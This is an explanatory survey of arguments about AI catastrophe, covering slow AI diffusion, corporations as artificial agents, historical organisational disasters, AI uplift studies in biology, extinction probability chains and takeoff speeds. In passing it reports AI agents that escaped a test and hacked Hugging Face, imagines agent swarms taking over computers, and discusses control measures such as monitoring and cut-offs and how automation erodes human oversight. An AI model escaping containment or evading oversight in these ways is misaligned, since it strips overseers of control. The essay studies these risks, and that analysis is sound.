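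Narayanan and Kapoor start by distinguishing between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Electric motors brought little improvement in productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also note that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old, but trying a tool is still much easier than reorganising a company around it.

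Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that safety depends on eliminating misalignment. An organisation can give a system only the access it needs for a task, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when something looks wrong. Preventing misuse also requires defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and secure browsers provide better protection than training the model to refuse. They rely on markets and regulation to limit accidents. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a better safety record than Cruise and did better commercially, partly because Cruise lost its licence.

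They know that this doesn't always work. They think social media companies, which have competed hard, have neglected safety. Regulators have been slow to act because it is difficult to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large omission because states at war have the worst record of causing harm among ordinary organisations.

In one passage, Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the view that a badly managed company could cause a catastrophe. They concede that the market would not protect against a company so large that it "might take down civilization with it", for instance if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents.

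This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor make *resilience* the aim of policy. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning, and a government can build it without knowing which shock will come. They recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a healthy free press, and wide access to AI for people who defend computer systems. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which means trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because if most of the economy relied on a handful of models, a flaw in one could cause failures everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares want almost the opposite policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if they are wrong, wider access could make a superintelligence harder to control.

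They agree with Kasirzadeh that slow social damage deserves more attention than a sudden takeover, and their own list of risks includes mass surveillance, job losses, inequality and the erosion of trust. But they consider these risks "unlikely to be existential". They also think Kasirzadeh's account relies too much on villains such as cyberattackers, since people using AI for ordinary commercial purposes can do much of the damage.

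### The 2026 restatement and its critics

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while announcing a new research organisation. The three call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They distinguish their view from that of AI executives who expect a century of progress in a few years, and from that of people who want to protect existing professions from any disruption.

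They doubt that automated research is here yet. They argue that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with checkable answers but much less on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, so the results could prove them wrong fairly soon. Their new statement also puts more emphasis on reform. In their view, institutions provide stability but need serious changes to keep doing so, and resilience is the most neglected defence.

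In 2025, the AI Futures Project published one of the strongest criticisms of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, in the article that describes Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. Its main objection to the claim that AI will spread slowly is that people don't wait for AI to be proven safe before using it, as Grok's users showed. If businesses and governments are equally impatient, the cautious adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe won't provide much protection, and self-improving AI could shorten the delay further.

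Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so a long series of decisions separates a new ability from its effects on society. Many of the limits on what AI can do, such as laws, budgets and permissions, are outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

This answers the point about self-improvement well but the point about impatience less well, because the limits exist only if the people in charge enforce them. It also assumes that AI is harmless until someone deploys it, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

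### Correction after dependence

Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with Kulveit and colleagues about many of the things that will go wrong, but they disagree about what happens when an institution that has come to depend on AI discovers that the AI is doing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the institution to correct itself, as industries have done before, because people will still have control over the AI and will suffer if they don't use it. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the correction to fail, because dependence on AI would take away people's power to demand it and the institution's reasons to carry it out.

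Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that a slow decline could leave society moderately harmed for long. He argued that if people have AI that is fairly well aligned, they will use it to build better AI and reverse most of the damage. If they have already lost the power to reverse it, they will go on to lose nearly everything. On this view, the time to watch is just before institutions lose the ability to change course.

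Institutions have corrected failures before, but never after becoming dependent in this way. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably helped to send American share prices plunging within minutes, regulators introduced new automatic pauses in trading. They could do so because they didn't need trading algorithms to run their own offices. A tax authority that had replaced most of its inspectors with AI would find correction much harder if it began to suspect the AI of favouring certain companies. It would have to investigate with the system it suspected, borrow someone else's, or spend years hiring and training inspectors while the revenue stopped coming in.

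## Whether corporations are already a kind of superintelligence

Some writers think we already live with powerful artificial systems that don't share our goals, namely corporations. A large company can do things no individual could, and it often keeps pursuing profit when many of the people inside it would prefer something else. Some people conclude that if corporations are superintelligent, humanity has lived with superintelligence for a couple of centuries and might survive superintelligent AI too. Others conclude that corporations may be the real danger and AI a distraction from them.

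### Slow AI and artificial agents

Elon Musk once illustrated the danger of AI with a system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied that technology companies already behave like this, because they try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors while ignoring the consequences. Chiang argues that the strawberry-picking AI lacks *insight*, the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. The people who run corporations presumably have insight, but he says capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

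Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* that same month. He argues that every company has a stated goal, such as making cars or beer, and a hidden goal of generating revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Companies usually earn revenue by making the cars or the beer, but sometimes they get the law changed instead. Stross treats carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers as a single system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year. Road deaths are about that high, but people want cars and rely on them to get to work, so the car industry is a poor example of a system whose goal nobody shares.

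Runciman (2023) makes the comparison most carefully, in *The Handover*. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's 1651 description of the state as an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection. Runciman thinks modern states and corporations are artificial agents of this kind, and that they spread because people can copy the design, as the prosperity of both Denmark and South Korea suggests. He credits them with helping people live longer and become richer, but also blames them for world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

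Runciman thinks states have "superagency", meaning that they make recognisably human decisions with consequences far beyond anything an individual could achieve. He doesn't think they are superintelligent. Hobbes believed that groups tended to be stupider than their members, and wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. Superagency explains how people of ordinary intelligence can do large-scale harm.

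These artificial agents can also outlive the people in them. Runciman mentions the Catholic Church, which has lasted two thousand years. Individual companies are less durable. Stross reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. He attributes this mainly to takeovers, though much of a company's business usually continues under its new owner.

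### What a resemblance can prove

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the record of corporations is a reason to doubt that AI would destroy humanity. Corporations are more capable than any individual and have goals that differ from humanity's, yet humanity has survived. This is a good reply to the claim that these two properties are enough to cause a catastrophe. The record is less comforting if it includes states, which are the most powerful human organisations and have built thousands of nuclear weapons. It is also reassuring only to the extent that corporations resemble superintelligence.

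Chiang concluded that fear of superintelligence reveals more about technologists than about AI, since Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image". In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that a thing's resemblance to something else is no evidence that it will never exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody thinks this makes fusion power impossible. Alexander added that the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, and only later spread to Silicon Valley. He accepted part of the comparison, noting that Facebook's employees know people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

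Chiang's one argument about AI itself is that a system clever enough to outwit humanity should be clever enough to see that covering the planet in strawberries is a bad idea. His account of corporations counts against this, because if people with insight can run an organisation that acts without any, intelligence alone might not stop an AI from pursuing a bad goal.

### What a company can do that its staff cannot

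Yudkowsky compares companies with superintelligence one property at a time in the Arbital encyclopedia entry *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Companies do best on jobs that people can divide into pieces and work on at the same time. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. When a job can't be divided, a company does about as well as one very able person. Microsoft could have entered its best Go player in a tournament in 2010, but that player would have lost to the world champion, and tens of thousands of colleagues could have done little to help.

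AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, makes the same point by arguing that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity. The site concludes that corporations come closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence but fall well short of it.

Adding more people to a problem helps a company less and less. Suppose each person proposes one idea, and the ideas' scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the company always picks the best idea, its choice will score about 115 on average with ten people, 125 with a hundred and 132 with a thousand. Real companies would gain less, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers don't always recognise the best idea.

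### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Microsoft hosted a chess game that tested how well a huge group could do a job that is hard to divide. Garry Kasparov, the strongest player in the world, played White against anyone with an internet connection. Four advisers aged 14 to 19 each recommended moves for Black, and the public voted. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that about 5,000 people voted, but much of the serious analysis came from 10 to 20 regulars on a bulletin board. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, gathered their ideas and argued for the best ones in public.

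The World played very well for 50 moves. It surprised Kasparov with a new idea on move 10 and reached an endgame that later computer analysis proved to be a draw. Then voters narrowly rejected the analysts' choice on moves 51 and 52, amid claims of ballot stuffing. On move 54, Krush and other analysts backed a pawn move that gave Kasparov a forced win, and voters chose it over another adviser's queen move, which would have drawn. Four moves later, an email failure kept Krush's advice off the website, and the World chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

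Somebody had found the right 54th move, but the voters couldn't tell it was right. Companies have the same problem, since a brilliant idea is of little use if the people in charge think it is bad. A company can avoid the chaos of a public vote by letting its most capable person decide, but its decisions will then be only about as good as that person's.

One game is weak evidence, and the result was close. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, though he would have easily beaten most of the voters individually. The game suggests that good organisation can bring a large group near the level of the best individual, which is impressive but well short of superintelligence.

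### The other limits on companies

A company also can't think faster than its staff. AISafety.info notes that a company will never write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires.

Companies rarely improve how they make decisions, either. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky gives the example of internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and the prices serve as forecasts. Very few companies have one, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. A company can't redesign its employees' brains, and attempts to improve its decisions often just add bureaucracy. Outsiders can frequently see a better strategy than the company's own, which is why its share price may fall when it announces a foolish decision.

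The remaining limits exist because a company consists of people. Tobacco companies did enormous harm, but their employees would have objected to a plan that killed them too. A manager who arranged the murder of a rival company's chief executive would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to other people. A company also has to deal with governments, competitors and customers, who can think as fast as its staff.

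O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, has less faith in human restraint because executives and directors often hold stock options, so they benefit from the profits they are supposed to keep in check. The disasters at Bhopal, Boeing and Purdue support his view, since many people at the companies involved went along with decisions that endangered strangers. But people are much more likely to resist a plan that would kill their own families. This is one reason to expect human staff to be a weak safeguard against large harm but a much stronger one against extinction.

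The comparison with corporations supports the claim that misdirected organisations can do great damage with ordinary intelligence. A superintelligence could still be worse, because it might have none of the limits that have helped people to control companies. Yudkowsky thinks that calling corporations "the real danger" changes the subject, unless the speaker has first argued that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. That is too strict, because a person can worry about both. The two dangers are also connected, since, as O'Reilly points out, corporations build AI systems and pass on their own objectives to them.

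### When the staff are AI

The comparison so far assumes that companies employ people. Runciman observes that states and corporations have never managed to "escape entirely from their human origins", and that thinking machines may change this. A company staffed largely by AI agents would have only some of the limits on Yudkowsky's list.

A fully automated firm would still be best at work that divides into pieces, but it could do much more of it. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every change to the company's software and answer every customer, all following one vision. Patel argues that this would eliminate the *principal-agent problem*, in which employees pursue something other than the company's interests.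 It would do so between the chief executive and the managers, but shareholders would still have to trust the chief executive. All 30,000 copies would also share any bad goal the AI had.

Copying alone would not give the company better ideas. A thousand copies of a mediocre strategist are likely to produce mediocre strategy, so the limit that Kasparov's game illustrates would still partly apply to roughly human-level AI. But speed can make up for some of this. An agent that thinks fifty times faster than a person could give each daily move in a chess game fifty days of thought.

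Speed would also give the company a stronger reason to remove its human managers. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which people spend five approving decisions. With human staff, scrapping the approvals would save only 5% of the time. If AI does the other 95 hours of work twenty times faster, the project takes 9.75 hours, and scrapping the approvals would save more than half of that. The larger saving could lead the company to drop this safeguard even if nobody there had become more reckless.

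Replacing employees with copies of one AI system could also make refusal more uniform. Suppose a fraud needs the cooperation of 50 employees, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 92%. If 50 copies of one AI system all make the same choice, and that choice has a 5% chance of being to report, the chance is only 5%. Uniformity could also help, because developers can train a model to refuse to take part in fraud. If the training works, every copy will refuse, including those under a manager who would have bullied a human into silence. However, a company that wanted obedient staff could look for a different model, so whether its staff refused would depend on which models were for sale and who had trained them.

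Legal exposure would also weaken, because nobody can send an AI agent to prison and the threat of punishment could deter only the remaining humans. Fortune (2026) describes the technologist Daniel Miessler's vision of a company managed by AI, where people hold the AI accountable for the work instead of doing it themselves. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes companies that keep a human board but almost no human managers.

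Those people might know little about what the agents were doing. Someone responsible for a thousand agents, each making 50 decisions a day, would have 50,000 decisions to check. At a minute each, she could check 480 in an eight-hour day, or about 1%. Prosecutors often have to prove that a person knew about a crime, and in such a company perhaps nobody did. A law that held directors responsible regardless of what they knew would give them a reason to slow the agents down, though the company would then lose some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

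A company like this could lose most of the people inside it who could restrain it, even if none of its systems were superintelligent. Consumer demand limits how far this could go. The economist Alex Imas told Fortune that if nobody works, nobody can buy what the companies make. But that problem arises when every company automates, and the first companies to do so could still sell to people who earned their wages elsewhere.

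The limits imposed from outside a company would probably last longest. An automated company would still need electricity, a bank account and courts to enforce its contracts, and a government could cut it off from all of them. Blake Smith, reviewing *The Handover*, notes that Runciman sees states and corporations as our best means of restraining AI. Runciman also worries that states and corporations might instead cooperate with AI and leave people out.

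## How large the harm can get without superintelligence

States have killed far more people than companies have, so their record is the best guide to how much harm organisations run by ordinary people can do. Outside war, the worst case is probably the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to turn a poor farming country into an industrial power within a few years. Most estimates put the deaths at about 15 million or more, which is well into the range of a global catastrophe. The famine did not depend on advanced technology.

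### The Great Leap Forward famine

In November 1957 Mao announced that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how he dealt with colleagues who doubted it. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning, had argued for a slower pace, and in 1958 Mao pressed them into publicly confessing their mistakes. Cautious provincial leaders lost their posts while enthusiasts were promoted, so officials everywhere could see that optimistic news would help their careers.

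On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September the record claim was 64 tonnes. Claims for rice rose from 24 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September, roughly sixty times what Chinese rice farmers get today. All 22 provinces listed by Fan and colleagues overstated their 1958 harvest to the central government. Jilin overstated least, by 13%. Sichuan reported twice what it had grown, and Shandong about four times.

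Leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were inflated, but they greatly underestimated by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier responsible for agriculture, made what he thought was a cautious allowance for exaggeration and told Mao that the harvest would be 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. The actual harvest was about 200 million tonnes.

The government acted on these figures. Mao worried about what to do with the surplus and proposed sowing less grain, and the sown area fell by about a tenth in 1959. Some 41 million people had already left farm work, many of them to make iron and steel. The state also forced villages to sell it grain, a system called procurement, and set its targets based on the harvest it expected. If a village grew 100 tonnes but its officials reported 200, a target of 30% of the reported harvest would take 60 tonnes and leave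 the villagers 40 instead of 70. Grain output fell by 15% in 1959, yet procurement rose by at least 10%, and China exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

The government had also cut itself off from other sources of bad news. It had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage, and it filled the newspapers with reports of record harvests. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial offices to publish whatever figures pleased local leaders and keep the true ones in case Beijing asked. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports in the summer of 1959, Mao purged him. At least a million people died in Xinyang, a single prefecture in Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders hid the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving, and Mao heard about the deaths in October 1960.

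Historians disagree about how much Mao knew before then. Fan and colleagues look for evidence in how much grain left each province, which Beijing decided, and how much was sold back to hungry villages, which provincial officials decided. In 1959 officials in the worst-hit provinces were already selling more grain back, but Beijing did not start sparing those provinces until 1961. The economists conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and Beijing largely did not. But a government that knew and didn't care would have produced the same pattern, and the historian Frank Dikötter argues that Mao did know and pressed on. The economists also acknowledge that Beijing received a few reports of shortages in 1959 and told the senders to solve the problem themselves.

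In either case, the local officials were conflicted, because they understood the danger but feared for their careers. Mao was conflicted too if Dikötter is right, but if the economists are right he was incompetent, and largely to blame for his own ignorance because he had punished the people who could have corrected it.

Relief worked quickly once the Chinese government decided to provide it. In 1961 the government imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain, cut procurement and began sending workers back to the countryside. The economists estimate that deaths fell from about ten million in 1960 to two million in 1961.

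Nobody counted the deaths from China's Great Leap Forward famine at the time. Demographers estimate how many more people died than in normal years, so their totals depend on what they treat as normal and on how many deaths they think went unrecorded. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward*, which is sceptical of the high estimates, gives the official Chinese figure of 16.5 million. An EBSCO reference article says scholarly estimates range from 15 to 50 million, and *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* reports that the most commonly cited figure is about 30 million. Thirty million was about 1% of the world's population. The Second World War killed around 80 million people, between 3% and 4% of everyone alive, and no organised human activity in modern history has killed more in so short a time.

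A company today could not do what Mao's government did, because it can't seize crops, close markets or jail its critics. The East India Company could do some of these things after it gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765. When drought brought famine in 1769 and 1770, the company kept collecting the tax. Its governor, Warren Hastings, later reported that perhaps a third of the population had died, and that revenue in 1771 was higher than before the famine. Modern historians think the toll was lower, but probably above a million. A company with the powers of a state can therefore take part in a global catastrophe. The risk from companies that own AI depends heavily on how much power it would give them.

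### The false alarm of 1983

The largest harm ordinary organisations could cause is a nuclear war, and they have come close to one more than once. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

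Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had in fact triggered the satellites' sensors. Petrov later said he had not been certain, and that a colleague with purely military training would probably have reported an attack.

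A different report from Petrov might not have started a war. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radar too. But they would have had only minutes to decide. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight. That is over sixty times the death toll of the Second World War. People of ordinary intelligence would have made the decision, using a faulty warning system.

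### Aum Shinrikyo and Sverdlovsk

Small groups have done much less harm than states, even when they meant to do a great deal. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and wanted to hasten it. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained chemists and biologists, and a lot of money. It tried several times to attack people with biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody that way. In 1993 members spread anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless. The cult had more success with nerve gas, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack injured thousands of people and killed more than a dozen, far fewer than Asahara had hoped to kill.

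Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a report published in 2011. They found that the cult's strict hierarchy had made it easy to start weapons programmes but had distorted its judgement of how well they were going. This weakness saved lives because Aum was trying to kill people, but the same weakness in Mao's government killed millions.

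The Soviet army had the skill that Aum lacked, and its laboratory in Sverdlovsk produced lethal anthrax. In April 1979 some of it leaked. According to the former Soviet weapons scientist Ken Alibek, this happened because one shift removed a clogged filter and the next started the machinery without replacing it. At least 66 people died in the city of more than a million, and nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself.

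A contagious disease would have spread beyond Sverdlovsk. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s came back almost unchanged, and many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It spread worldwide and, by a common estimate, killed about 700,000 people. Sverdlovsk is therefore only modest reassurance about accidents, since the harm was limited largely by the choice of a germ that isn't contagious.

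Aum is better evidence about deliberate harm, though it is only one group. It wanted to kill vast numbers of people but lacked the skill, whereas the Soviet Union had the skill but also had strong reasons not to use it, including the likelihood of retaliation. Very few organisations have had both the skill and the wish, and the difficulty of acquiring the skill has probably saved a great many lives.

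### Whether AI removes the limit on deliberate harm

AI could weaken this protection by giving expert advice to people like Asahara's followers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The report also describes a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

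Answering written questions well is easier than working in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who used AI for biology tasks on a computer were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study by scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that the main barrier for untrained people is often skill rather than knowledge.

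The best evidence on skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory and a series of tasks modelled on the steps needed to make a virus. Half could use the best AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the central tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more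 helpful than any AI model.

This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which are now well out of date. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice. If bad advice held the novices back as much as their poor manual skills did, a repeat of the trial could turn out differently.

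The result for the group without AI is also worrying. If 6.6% of novices can finish such tasks with only the internet, an organisation that recruited ten would have about an even chance that at least one would succeed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues on other grounds that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. But the volunteers worked openly, with equipment and materials supplied, and they were not making a weapon. Aum had to do everything in secret, and its leader didn't want to be told when the work was failing.

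Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because trained people need less help and can more easily tell good advice from bad. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. In future, AI might replace some of the laboratory worker's skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work OpenAI's newest model can do by itself, though so far only in simulation and on harmless organisms.

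The public evidence therefore suggests that AI has weakened the limit on deliberate harm but not yet removed it. Bengio and colleagues note that this evidence is thin, partly because researchers who tested AI on real weapons development might break the law. How much protection remains will depend heavily on ordinary organisations. A developer can block dangerous requests and watch for people who keep making them, but users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. One survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. A manager who released a dangerous model without safeguards to keep up with a competitor could help cause a pandemic, even if nobody had built a superintelligence.

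### Why extinction needs a separate argument

A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people, roughly as many as were alive when farming began. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in many different places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a disaster that destroys most of civilisation may still leave survivors who can adapt. Anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain what would happen to those survivors.

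Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain that runs from an initiating failure through spread and failed intervention to catastrophe, and then to failed recovery. China's famine followed every step except the last. False harvest reports started it, procurement spread the damage to most of the country, and for two years nobody with enough power intervened. Then the government changed course and bought grain abroad, and the population was soon growing again. Recovery would be harder if a disaster hit every country at once, because nobody would have grain to sell. Even so, billions of people would survive a nuclear war by Xia and colleagues' estimate.

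With AI, the initiating failure might be a swarm of agents taking over computers, as Amodei fears. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how the damage could then feed on itself. A breakdown in communications slows the repair crews, for example, and the slow repairs prolong the breakdown. A society might still have its engineers and equipment but be unable to get them to the right place. They separate the risk of such a catastrophe from the risk that it becomes permanent:

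P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

*Q* is the chance that the catastrophe, once it happens, does not become existential. The last term covers routes with no sudden disaster, such as gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers into the formula because nobody has good estimates.

The probabilities would be hard to get right. Suppose the initiating failure has a 50% chance, and someone estimates each of the four later steps separately at 20%. Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0008, or one chance in 1,250. Extinction can look so unlikely because multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a small number.

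But the steps may share a cause. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the world is fragile, because the same AI model runs the power grids, the monitoring systems and the emergency services. Each later step has an 80% chance in a fragile world and a 5% chance in a sturdy one. The average for each step is still 20%, since 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. But the chance of the whole chain is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.05⁴), or about 4.1%, which is about fifty times what it would be if the steps were independent.

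| Step | Chance judged separately | Chance if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating failure | 50% | 50% |
| Spread | 20% | 20% |
| Failed intervention | 20% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 79% |
| Failed recovery | 20% | 80% |
| All five | 0.08% | 4.1% |

Once a failure has spread, the world is probably the fragile kind, so the next defence will probably fail too. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is estimated assuming the earlier failures have happened, as in the right-hand column. It gives the wrong answer when people treat the steps as independent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this mistake for safeguards in particular, because safeguards that look separate may rely on the same communications or institution.

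They also answer the objection that superintelligence is required. They argue that a system can be dangerous without surpassing people at everything if it has specialised abilities, runs in a great many places, or controls something institutions can't do without. But they concede that this doesn't show that a moderately capable system could cause an existential catastrophe.

That concession matters because superintelligence would make the most difference at the last step. If a faulty model ran every power grid, a failure could spread unchecked and kill millions. It is much harder to see how that failure would keep farmers who had never relied on the model from planting the next year's crop, whereas a hostile superintelligence could go looking for them.

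## Whether AI capabilities jump

If AI ability rises gradually, people will probably see weaker systems go wrong before they face a hostile superintelligence, and organisations could fix the causes of small accidents while the damage is still limited. If ability jumps, the first serious failure might involve a system that nobody can stop. This difference largely explains why Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to correct their mistakes, while Yudkowsky and Soares put little faith in lessons from today's models. Gradual progress gives people the chance to learn, but they may not take it. NASA saw damaged O-rings for years before the Challenger disaster and kept launching shuttles.

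### From "foom" to slow takeoff

Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a *takeoff*. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about its speed in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that repeatedly improved its own design, using each gain in ability to make the next improvement, and went from unimpressive to far beyond human in weeks or even hours. People came to call this "foom". Hanson replied that progress comes from many small improvements, which inventors sell and competitors copy, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. He still thought machine minds might one day make the world economy double every month or so, but he expected many firms to grow together.

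Ten years later, in his essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because someone will build a fairly useful AI before anyone builds an extremely useful one, and companies looking for profit are unlikely to leave a large improvement for one inventor to make all at once. The usual counterexample is that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so they are less likely to overlook an easy change that makes an enormous difference.

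So far, AI development has looked more like Hanson's and Christiano's accounts than Yudkowsky's. It has taken thousands of researchers at competing companies and vast amounts of money. Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that developers had completed several training runs much bigger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, without a very large jump in ability. But Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens once AI does the research, and steady progress by human researchers is weak evidence about that.

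Christiano could still be wrong by his own test. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, or roughly 13% over four years, which is far short of doubling. If AI soon made output double within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and the takeoff would count as fast.

### A simple model of self-improvement

The simplest mathematical model of AI that improves itself is:

dA/dt = k·A^φ

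Here *A* is the AI's ability, *dA/dt* is how fast it is rising, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent φ (phi) describes how present ability affects further progress. Better AI does more research, which raises φ, but researchers make the easiest discoveries first, which lowers it.

In this model each doubling of ability takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

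| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4 years | 12 months | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 23 years | 12 months | 16 days |
| All ten, for a thousandfold rise | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

When φ is below 1, AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. When φ equals 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and at 1.5 the formula gives infinite ability after about 41 months. In practice, growth would speed up until something outside the formula, such as hardware limits, stopped it. The curve never jumps, but the first five doublings take 34 months and the next five take six, which would feel like a jump to anyone who had planned around the first five.

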